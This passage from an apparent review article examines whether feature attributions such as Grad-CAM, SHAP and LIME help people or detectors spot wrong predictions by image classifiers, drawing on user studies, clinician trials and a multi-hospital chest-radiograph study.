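Yamauchi and colleagues provide better numbers, although their explanations are short phrases and not feature attributions. Their method, FaithTrace, begins with about 130 candidate phrases for each prediction. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a shared space, to find the direction in which the classifier's internal features would have to move to match a phrase better. It then measures how much a small step in that direction raises the score of the predicted class:

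$$I_c = g_c(z + \epsilon v) - g_c(z)$$

Here $z$ is the classifier's internal representation of the image, $v$ is the direction for the phrase, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $g_c$ is the score for class $c$. Phrases with more influence count as more faithful. The directional score is this influence per unit of step size, for a very small step. Insertion, a second measure, sums the changes in the network's confidence over several larger steps.

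They calculated both measures for a general sample of 1,000 photographs and for 100 misclassified photographs per network. The networks presumably classified most of the general sample correctly. The table shows the averages for the three best phrases.

| Network | Directional score, general sample | Directional score, errors | Insertion, general sample | Insertion, errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
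| ResNet-18 | 0.132 | 0.190 | 0.087 | 0.250 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.138 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 1.183 | 1.700 | 0.073 | 0.297 |
| ViT | 0.122 | 0.130 | 0.019 | 0.087 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.110 | 0.311 |

Explanations of wrong predictions scored higher on both measures than explanations of correct ones for all five networks, so higher faithfulness scores were, if anything, associated with errors. Yamauchi and colleagues used the results to compare explanation methods and didn't test error detection, so we don't know how much the scores for right and wrong predictions overlap.

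Much of the difference in insertion probably comes from confidence. The measure uses a sigmoid function to convert the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up into a number between 0 and 1. This function is steep near a gap of zero and almost flat for large gaps. Raising the gap from 0 to 0.1 increases the number by 0.025, but raising it from 4 to 4.1 increases it by less than 0.002. Wrong predictions usually have smaller gaps, so the same change in the gap affects their scores more. The scores for randomly chosen phrases support this explanation. On a companion measure, which moves the features away from the phrase, their score for ResNet-18 rose from 0.046 in the general sample to 0.158 for errors. The directional score avoids this problem by using the raw class score, and most of its differences are proportionally smaller.

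The phrases may also make wrong predictions sound more reasonable than they are. FaithTrace prompts language models for candidate descriptions relevant to the predicted class. If the network classifies a jay as a heron, the candidates are descriptions of herons. FaithTrace then picks the most influential ones, so its explanation may well be faithful, but it is unlikely to reveal that the bird looks like a jay.

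### Filter activity and the true class

Hartley and colleagues report a much clearer difference between right and wrong predictions. For each image, they measured how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributed to the true class's score, subtracted the filter's average contribution over training images of that class, and averaged the differences over all filters. With VGG16, the result was negative for 87% of misclassified images but only 46% of correctly classified ones. With ResNet50, the figures were 90% and 48%.

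The measure needs the true class, so it can't detect errors in unlabelled images. It's also almost a copy of the network's score. The identity for class activation maps implies that the contributions of ResNet50's filters add up to the class score minus a bias, apart from a constant factor. The measure should therefore rank images within a class just as the score does, and Hartley and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.999 for ResNet50 and 0.998 for VGG16. An image is misclassified when another class outscores the true one, so misclassified images are expected to have low scores for their true class.

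They also tried to correct errors by blanking out the regions that activated the most unusual filter. This fixed 5,116 of VGG16's misclassified images, or about 36%, counting an image as fixed if any of the many combinations of region size and number of regions worked. The best single combination fixed 1,459. Choosing the filter also required knowing the true class, so the method is a tool for studying known errors. It was useful for that in the goldfish case, which the heatmaps couldn't explain.

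### Odd heatmaps of simple shapes

People may disagree about which pixels in a photograph ought to matter. Tjoa and Guan avoided much of this difficulty by drawing artificial cells of nine types, plus a tenth class of empty images. Some of the cells are circles that differ only in whether they have a bar, a plus sign or a number of tails. The program that draws each image also produces an ideal heatmap, which marks the distinguishing features strongly and the rest of the cell weakly.

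They trained three networks, with average accuracies of 95%, 98% and 99%, and compared the heatmaps from eight attribution methods with the ideal ones. Most methods did badly. Many highlighted only the edges of a cell, left its interior blank or scattered dots over the background. Two correctly classified cells of the same type could get heatmaps of quite different quality. Because nearly all the predictions were correct, most of the poor heatmaps must be for correct predictions.

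Clear explanations of errors were also too rare for a reader to rely on. In one case, a cell with a plus sign had a shape that looked like a tail, and the network mistook it for a cell with one tail. DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks, highlighted the misleading shape in this case but not in some similar errors. For many other wrong predictions, Tjoa and Guan couldn't tell what the highlighted regions meant.

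The ideal heatmaps are a strict standard, and some of the low scores result from choices such as how to treat negative values. The methods might also be faithfully showing that the networks rely on edges. Such a network can still be right 99% of the time, even though its heatmaps don't match human intuition.

Tjoa and Guan then built a network that learns to produce the ideal heatmaps directly, along with the class. Its heatmaps were far more intuitive, with an average precision and recall above 0.8, while the other methods barely exceeded a precision of 0.4. But the network classified only 90% of the test images correctly. It was much smaller and had less training data, so the lower accuracy may have nothing to do with the heatmaps. Still, training a model to give intuitive explanations doesn't guarantee correct answers. It doesn't guarantee faithful explanations either, because the network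 learns to draw the heatmap as a separate task.

Tjoa and Guan observe that the heatmaps for wrong predictions were generally inconsistent. One marked the edge of a cell as a distinguishing feature, although the cell had no tail. A person could spot this error by looking at the image, but most real images lack such simple features. Tjoa and Guan also didn't measure how often the heatmaps for correct predictions were inconsistent.

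### Attributions true to the model and true to the data

An attribution can be faithful in more than one way. When features are correlated, SHAP values depend on how the method fills in the unknown features, as with the ignored feature in the malware study. Günther and colleagues describe the two usual choices. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known ones. Observational SHAP, also called conditional SHAP, draws them from the cases that match the known features. Researchers often call the interventional results "true to the model" and the observational results "true to the data".

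Suppose a model outputs its first feature, $f(x) = x_1$, and $x_2$ is a perfect copy of $x_1$ in the data. Both features have a mean of 0 and equal 1 for the input in question. The table gives the expected output for each set of known features.

| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. We can infer $x_1$ from $x_2$ only if we respect the correlation. In the interventional version, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so the SHAP values are (1, 0). In the observational version, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the average is (0.5, 0.5).

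Someone who wants to know what the model uses should prefer (1, 0), since the model ignores $x_2$, but someone who wants to know which features carry information about the output may prefer (0.5, 0.5), since either feature alone provides it. Both pairs add up to 1, so the choice can't affect how well the total detects errors.

The choice between interventional and observational values can affect whether an error changes the attributions. Suppose the model outputs $x_1$ and the correct answer is $x_2$, which is normally a copy of $x_1$. The model is right as long as the copy is perfect. If a fault changes $x_2$ to 0 while $x_1$ stays at 1, the model still outputs 1, which is now wrong. The interventional values stay at (1, 0), but the observational values change from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), because knowing $x_2 = 0$ now suggests an output of 0. In this example, only the values that are less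 faithful to the model change with the error. But they change because the two features disagree, which a program could check without any attribution. If the correct answer were $x_1$, the same change would occur with a correct prediction.

The phrase "true to the data" can mislead, because both versions average the model's outputs without using the true outcome. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the real outcome. For example, a study might explain a model of customer churn and conclude that the features with large SHAP values make customers leave.

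Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions match the true effects of features, using simulated data in which they knew those effects. On average, the attributions often had the right direction and order of importance. There were large exceptions even when the model was accurate, so high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features caused the most problems. Equally accurate models could have very different attributions, but when their attributions agreed, they were more likely to match the true effects. Researchers can use this agreement to check attributions across a whole dataset, but not to test whether a single prediction is right.

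### The objection that SHAP values misrepresent relevance

Some critics argue that SHAP values do not even describe the model. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) base their argument on sets of features that guarantee a prediction. These sets are like the pixel sets of Wu and colleagues, except that the remaining features may take any value. A set counts as an explanation if dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation and irrelevant otherwise.

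*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a model with two features, each equal to 0 or 1, to illustrate the problem.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | -0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees this output, and fixing $x_2$ doesn't, so $x_1$ is the only relevant feature. If all four inputs are equally likely, the base value is 0.75. Knowing only $x_1$ raises the expected output to 1, while knowing only $x_2$ raises it to 1.25. The SHAP values are therefore

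$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

The relevant feature gets zero attribution and the irrelevant one gets all of it. These values are exact, so better estimation wouldn't help. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous models with the same problem, so it isn't limited to features with only a few possible values.

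Relevance in this sense is a different quantity from average contribution. Knowing $x_1$ raises the expected output by 0.25 if $x_1$ is added first and lowers it by 0.25 if $x_1$ is added second, so its average contribution is zero. Létoffé and colleagues call a SHAP value misleading when it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one. The SHAP value for $x_1$ is misleading by that definition, but the example doesn't show that SHAP values fail to measure what Lundberg and Lee defined.

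The reply seems right about the mathematics, but in practice many users would take a SHAP value of zero to mean that the model ignored the feature. In this example they would be badly wrong, because $x_1$ decides whether $x_2$ matters at all. Estimating SHAP values can add to the confusion. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP software's output with exact values, the two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

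Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the expected output with a score of 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, $x_1$ then gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. They compared the resulting rankings with those of SHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few features. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation. This fits the results for handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0, but not those for the small iris dataset, where it was 0.84.

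The total of the alternative scores would be useless for detecting errors. The full set of features always guarantees the prediction, and the empty set does so only if the model always gives the same output. For any other model, the scores therefore add up to 1 for every prediction, however confident the model is. Their pattern might still be informative, but both the alternative scores and the SHAP values depend only on the model, not on the correct output. If the correct output for (1, 1) were 1.5 instead of 1, the prediction would be wrong, but $x_1$ would still be the only relevant feature and the SHAP values would still be 0 and 0.25.

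## Whether people spot wrong predictions by looking at attributions

The strongest argument for showing attributions to people is that they can use knowledge the model lacks. If a network classifies an image as showing a collapsed lung, but the heatmap is brightest over the patient's shoulder, anyone who knows where the lungs are can see that something is wrong. People might therefore catch high-confidence errors that no score computed from the model could reveal.

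People can spot some wrong predictions from their own knowledge, which makes it hard to test whether attributions help. Someone who sees a goldfish labelled "roundworm" will reject the label without a heatmap. A fair study therefore compares people who see the input, the prediction and the classifier's confidence with people who also see the attribution.

The task matters too. Some researchers ask participants to predict what the model will do, which tests whether they understand it. Others ask whether a given prediction is right, which tests whether participants can detect errors. Others measure how good people's final decisions are when the model helps them, and these decisions can improve even if people catch fewer of the model's errors.

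### Predicting what the model will do

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in 14 photographs. With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images and the network's results on them. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these 12 examples. They predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without heatmaps (p = 0.045).

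Participants in both groups did much worse when the network was wrong. On average, they correctly predicted its output for 79.4% of true positives, 46.9% of false positives and 36.7% of false negatives. They expected the network to be correct about two-thirds of the time, but it was correct on only six of the 14 photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about each type of error, partly because it included no true negatives. They also found the heatmaps for missed animals nearly useless, because they usually highlight very little.

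Participants never saw a heatmap for the photograph they were judging, so the study measured what people learn about a network from examples. It provides little evidence about whether people can tell from a single heatmap that a prediction is wrong.

An earlier study tested something closer to error detection. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, used a network that answers questions such as "Is it raining?" about photographs. Participants saw the photograph and the question, but not the network's answer, and predicted whether the answer would be correct. In a second task, they predicted the answer itself. In all, 280 online workers took part.

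Always guessing that the network would be correct gives 58.3% accuracy, and untrained participants reached 62.7%. Participants who first practised on 50 examples, with immediate feedback, scored 13.1 points higher. Practice helped even more in the second task, where accuracy rose from 21.3% to 51.1%, as participants learned patterns in the network's answers, such as its tendency to answer "no" when asked about rain.

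Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested Grad-CAM heatmaps, the network's own attention maps and a bar chart of its five highest confidence values. None of them made a significant difference in either task, with or without practice. When the researchers did the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

They also trained automatic failure detectors for comparison. A threshold on the network's top confidence was 60% accurate, while a small neural network that received the probabilities of all 1,000 possible answers reached 81%. A detector that received the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap reached 73%, and one that received general image features instead of the heatmap reached 65%.

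So the heatmaps probably contained some information about the classifier's errors that participants missed. But the detectors had far more than 50 examples to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that people are worse at this task. It also doesn't show that heatmaps add anything to the full list of probabilities, because no detector received both.

### Judging a prediction from its heatmap alone

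In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. They hid the class names so that participants would rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation of a single prediction, then judged whether the prediction was correct. The table covers heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. The last column gives the error-detection AUROC calculated from these yes-or-no judgements.

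| Images and heatmap | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Implied AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.53 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.51 |

People are poor at spotting wrong predictions by looking at attributions. Kim and colleagues blame confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. They may be right, but the studies had no group without explanations, so participants may have tended to accept predictions even without seeing an explanation.

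In the main task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and tried to pick the one for the correct class. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This pattern would result if people picked the most convincing heatmap and that heatmap usually belonged to the class the network predicted.

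Participants also had trouble seeing which class the network had chosen. BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the largest sum, so the answer is in principle visible, but participants identified the predicted class only 50.4% of the time when BagNet classified a bird correctly and 30.0% of the time when it didn't. People evidently can't compare the sums reliably by eye.

Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, set a similar four-way choice with photographs of animals and received 20 to 25 responses per survey. Participants did best with Grad-CAM, choosing correctly 43.9% of the time, but scored 22.2% with Integrated Gradients, which is below chance. They also saw heatmaps for misclassified animals and rated how far these justified the mistake, on a scale from 1 to 5. All nine methods averaged slightly above the neutral 3, with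 a version of SHAP highest at 3.38. Samuel and colleagues count this as a strength, because they think a good explanation should make sense of an error. But a heatmap that seems to justify a wrong prediction doesn't help someone catch the error.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking for overly fine ratings and hiding information that the model uses, but these criticisms apply mainly to explanations built from patches of training images. For heatmaps, the missing class names are a bigger problem. A person can't tell that a heatmap is on the wrong object without knowing which object the network predicted, so HIVE doesn't test the strongest version of the view that attributions reveal misclassifications.

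Kim and colleagues repeated the ImageNet studies with each photograph's true class displayed, and participants did slightly worse. One explanation they offer is that people who know the true class favour heatmaps that fit the object neatly, even though a neat fit is a poor guide to which prediction is correct.

### Judging a prediction from its label, confidence and heatmap

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran a fairer test in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Their participants saw the photograph, the predicted label, the confidence score, a short definition of the class and three typical examples of it. They then said whether the label was correct. The main study had 320 lay participants. About half judged everyday ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged photographs of dog breeds.

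One group received no further help. Each of the others also received a Grad-CAM heatmap, an Extremal Perturbation heatmap, a salient-object heatmap, or the three most similar training images of the predicted class. The salient-object heatmap is a control, because it comes from a separate program that marks whatever stands out in a photograph, regardless of the classifier's reasons. SHAP isn't in the comparison because, in a pilot study, its heatmaps proved too noisy to be useful.

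| Help beyond label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On this measure, heatmaps hardly helped with everyday objects. With dogs, Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse. Two-thirds of the images in the pool were misclassified, half of those because the researchers had altered them with an adversarial attack. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%. Every group that judged dogs scored lower, which suggests that people accept labels too readily when they lack the knowledge to check them.

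The results look better for heatmaps on unaltered ImageNet photographs when Nguyen and colleagues weight each kind of image by how often it occurs in practice. An automatic rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.8% of the time. Heatmaps therefore added up to four points, in the condition where people knew most about the objects.

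But the gain may not come from seeing the classifier's reasons. With each of the three kinds of heatmap, including the salient-object heatmap, people beat the automatic rule by about six to eight points. Perhaps any heatmap makes people look at the main object more carefully. People with salient-object heatmaps also rejected labels more often than the others did, which in itself catches more errors.

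On unaltered photographs of dogs, the automatic rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse than the rule with or without heatmaps. Most participants couldn't tell similar breeds apart, and a heatmap that covers a dog's body doesn't show which feature distinguishes them.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar training images. These groups are tiny, but the result gives no sign that experience with heatmaps solves the problem.

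### Reading the label instead of the heatmap

Heatmaps may do little to help people spot wrong predictions because a wrong label often changes the heatmap very little. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after flipping 10% of the training labels. They compared its heatmap for a mislabelled training image with the heatmap for the same image from a network trained on the correct label. On a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 across all the attribution methods tested, which included LIME and SHAP. If the heatmap highlights the bird either way, a viewer can't tell from it that the label "dog" is wrong.

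This limits what people can see more than what a program could detect. In another of their tests, heatmaps of clothing images from quite different networks looked alike, but for many methods the pixel rankings were almost unrelated, a difference that an automatic detector might pick up.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw dog photographs alongside the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Each model condition has three median ratings, one for each attribution method.

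| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but overwhelmingly because they saw that the predicted breeds were wrong. Most noticed that the heatmaps for the model that relied on the background missed the part of the image they had expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. The testers judged whole models, so the evidence on single predictions is indirect. It suggests that people who can check a label will do that first, and that an odd heatmap is much less persuasive than a label they know is wrong.

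### Final decisions with a model's help

Many medical studies measure the accuracy of a doctor's final decision, which can rise even if the doctor catches fewer of the model's errors. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are right. A doctor who accepts 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones accepts 63 right recommendations and rejects three wrong ones, so she makes 66 correct decisions. If explanations lead her to accept 90% of each, she makes 82 correct decisions but catches only one error.

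A study can rule this out only if it includes enough wrong advice and gives the results for that advice separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations raised accuracy, but all the advice in it was correct, so the result doesn't show whether explanations help people spot wrong advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wrong advice in a large randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave clinicians in 13 US states short case descriptions with predictions from an AI model, and some clinicians also received image-based explanations. With a standard model and explanations, diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher than without AI, a figure that includes the benefit of the predictions themselves. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy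 fell by 11.3%, and explanations did not offset the harm.

This result is the strongest evidence against the view, because the conditions were close to the ones it describes. The clinicians had relevant knowledge, and according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that a biased model was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Showing clinicians the bad reasons wasn't enough to keep them from following the model's advice. The result can't exclude a small benefit, and clinicians who read heatmaps every day might do better.

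*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review of clinician studies, describes a smaller study that measured the heatmap's effect separately from the prediction's. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heatmap added. The second increase was not statistically significant, and part of it could come from looking at the scans a third time.

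The evidence on doctors is still limited. The review rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. *HyRA-CXR*, a 2026 paper on classifying chest radiographs, notes that very few studies have tested whether explanations help radiologists detect errors.

### Explanations that let a person check the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) offer the theory that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, which would account for these results. In their standard example, an AI system says that a maze has a way out. A person can check this only by solving the maze, which takes a long search. If the system also draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

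Verification can make even a poor model useful. Fok and Weld imagine a model that sorts images into 1,000 classes with an accuracy of 10%, and a person who is right 80% of the time alone. If the person can always tell when the model is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself. Her accuracy becomes

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.82$$

Feature attributions seldom allow this kind of check. A list of influential words in a film review shows why a model called the review positive, but a reader still has to read the review to know whether it is. As the goldfish examples showed, a model can also be wrong for a believable reason or right for a bad one. Fok and Weld make the same point, and add that a reader who correctly distrusts the explanation has only learned to ignore the model's advice and must still solve the problem without it. This may have happened to the clinicians,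 since knowing that bone density is irrelevant didn't tell them what the patient had.

Some predictions can't be verified when the decision is due, however clear the explanation. Whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 experiments from earlier studies and look for complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. In 21 experiments, teams given explanations did not achieve this. In three more they did, but so did teams given only the model's recommendation and confidence. The remaining five succeeded with explanations that Fok and Weld classify as allowing verification, such as the path through a maze. None of these five used feature importance or heatmaps, which were used in 20 of the other 24.

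The pattern is striking but a little too neat. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were known, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because a heatmap might help people catch some errors and still leave the person and model together less accurate than a very good model alone.

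The theory helps explain the clearest medical success for attributions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs. Those given AI predictions with explanations reached 83.8% balanced accuracy, compared with 79.1% for those given predictions alone. Balanced accuracy averages the share of diseased images and the share of healthy images classified correctly.

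Both groups had the same disease detection rate, 90.4%. If this is the share of diseased images they identified, the balanced accuracies imply that the group without explanations correctly cleared about 68% of healthy images and the group with explanations about 77%, so the whole benefit was fewer false alarms.

We would expect this if the explanations worked by letting people verify predictions. Because a lesion has a location, a heatmap can mark where the model predicts one, and a radiologist can look there and decide whether it is a lesion or, say, a blood vessel. If the model misses a lesion, the heatmap doesn't mark it, so the radiologist still has to search the whole image. The same would apply to an engineer who checks a marked stain on an insulator, but not to a clinician whose heatmap shows that a diagnosis is based on bone density, because looking at the bones doesn't confirm or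 refute the diagnosis.

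## Whether attributions add to confidence, and whether the gain survives at a new site

A hospital that installs a classifier gets the model's confidence with every prediction, so an attribution is useful for error detection only if it improves on confidence alone. The hospital also has different patients, scanners and practices from the one that supplied the training data. Classifiers often do worse at a new hospital, which makes a warning about individual errors more valuable. But a detector trained at the old hospital to recognize which attributions accompany errors may be wrong about the new one.

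Chapagai and colleagues tested both questions on chest radiographs. They believe they were the first to test whether explanations detect individual errors better than confidence does after a real change of hospital.

### Three sites and 303,768 decisions

A convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, were trained on NIH ChestX-ray14, a collection of chest radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. Both were then tested on 21,834 other radiographs from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital (part of the CheXpert dataset) and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi (the VinDr-CXR dataset). For each radiograph, a network decides separately whether each of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, is present. Each network made 303,768 decisions in total. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions, or flags, were wrong, depending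 on the network and the site.

The networks still ranked patients well at the new hospitals, but their thresholds worked badly there. At Stanford, DenseNet separated patients with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) from the rest with an AUROC of 0.83. With thresholds tuned on NIH data, however, DenseNet detected only one of the 121 cases, and ViT detected none.

Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses before the analysis:

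- Heatmaps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- False positives have less concentrated heatmaps than true positives.
- Adding this concentration to the model's confidence improves error detection at new hospitals.

Specifying them in advance matters because a search after the fact, across two networks, three sites, three attribution methods and a dozen findings, would almost certainly turn up some combination where heatmaps looked useful.

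### Anatomical enrichment

To measure concentration, the study uses a ratio called anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

Suppose the chest covers half of a radiograph and contains 80% of the positive attribution. Then $E = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, which is about the median for DenseNet's flags. A uniform heatmap scores 1, and a heatmap with 30% of its positive attribution inside the same chest scores 0.6.

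The division makes images from different hospitals more comparable, because a tightly cropped radiograph has a larger raw share of its heatmap inside the chest even if the heatmap is uniform. It doesn't fully remove the effect of cropping. A heatmap that lies entirely inside the chest scores 2 if the chest covers half the image, but only 1.67 if it covers 60%.

The chest region is drawn around the lungs and heart with a small border, and on average it contains 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists marked as abnormal. Enrichment is therefore a good test for a network that diagnoses a collapsed lung from the patient's shoulder, but it doesn't show whether a heatmap is on the right part of the chest.

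Shoulder cases were rare for DenseNet, where fewer than 3% of flags had an enrichment below 1. ViT's Grad-CAM heatmaps were nearly uniform, and between 21% and 51% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, depending on the site. Chapagai and colleagues consider Grad-CAM a weak method for ViT and rely more on LIME and SHAP for that model.

A separate test measured how often heatmaps pointed at the abnormality itself. Radiologists had marked the most representative point for 520 findings at Stanford, and that point fell inside a reference outline 88.8% of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap did so 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for ViT. Success varied between findings. Enlarged hearts are large targets, and DenseNet's heatmaps hit 96.4% of them at the NIH, but they hit only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lungs) in Hanoi.

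The heatmaps depended on what the networks had learned. When the researchers replaced the final layer's weights with random ones, the new heatmaps were almost unrelated to the old ones. So a heatmap that misses the abnormality may accurately show that the network used something else, or it may locate the evidence badly, and we can't tell which from the hit rate.

### Enrichment of right and wrong flags

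The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors among flags, so the errors are false positives. The combined detector is a logistic regression on the margin and on mirror agreement, which is how little the network's output changes when the radiograph is flipped left to right. Chapagai and colleagues fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and evaluated it on the other half and at the new hospitals.

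| Network and site | Enrichment | Margin | Combined | Combined with enrichment | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 | -0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 | -0.023 |
| ViT, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 | +0.000 |
| ViT, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.005 |
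| ViT, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.002 |

At the training hospital, enrichment was almost useless for identifying wrong flags. It became informative for DenseNet in Hanoi, but the margin was still more informative. Keeping only the half of DenseNet's Hanoi flags with the largest margins would have lowered the share that were wrong from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have lowered it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting half by enrichment would have raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

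Adding enrichment to the combined detector changed the AUROC by between -0.023 and +0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. Only the loss in Hanoi had an interval that excluded zero.

LIME and SHAP gave similar results to Grad-CAM. On up to 500 radiographs per site, enrichment computed from LIME had an AUROC of 0.496 for DenseNet at the NIH, 0.411 at Stanford and 0.600 in Hanoi. The AUROC for SHAP also went from below chance at the NIH to above chance in Hanoi, and neither method helped with ViT at any site. The overall pattern was similar even though the methods often gave different results for individual flags. For DenseNet, the enrichment values from LIME had rank correlations of only 0.06 to 0.45 with those from the other two methods.

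This failure occurred even though the attributions did not merely repeat the classifier's confidence. For flags, the rank correlation between enrichment and margin was at most 0.15 in absolute value, so enrichment contained information that the margin lacked, namely the location of the evidence. But that location was only weakly related to correctness. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive needs strong evidence for the finding, and this evidence lies in the chest just as it does for a true positive.

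### How a learned weight can point the wrong way

In the detector fitted at the NIH, enrichment had a standardised weight of -0.071. Enrichment two standard deviations above average therefore lowered a flag's estimated odds of being correct by about 13% (0.142 in log-odds). In Hanoi, flags with high enrichment were correct more often, so the detector lowered their estimated odds when it should have raised them.

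The relation can reverse even if enrichment is uninformative for every finding. Suppose enrichment is always 1.9 in heatmaps for enlarged hearts and always 1.4 in heatmaps for infiltration (a vague term for hazy patches in the lung). Two hospitals each receive 100 flags for each finding.

| Finding | Enrichment | Correct flags, hospital A | Correct flags, hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 1.9 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
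| Infiltration | 1.4 | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Within each finding, enrichment can't separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, because all its values are equal. Pooled over both findings, its error-detection AUROC is 0.38 at hospital A and 0.65 at hospital B. A detector trained at A would learn to flag predictions with concentrated heatmaps as likely errors, but at B those predictions are less likely to be wrong than the others.

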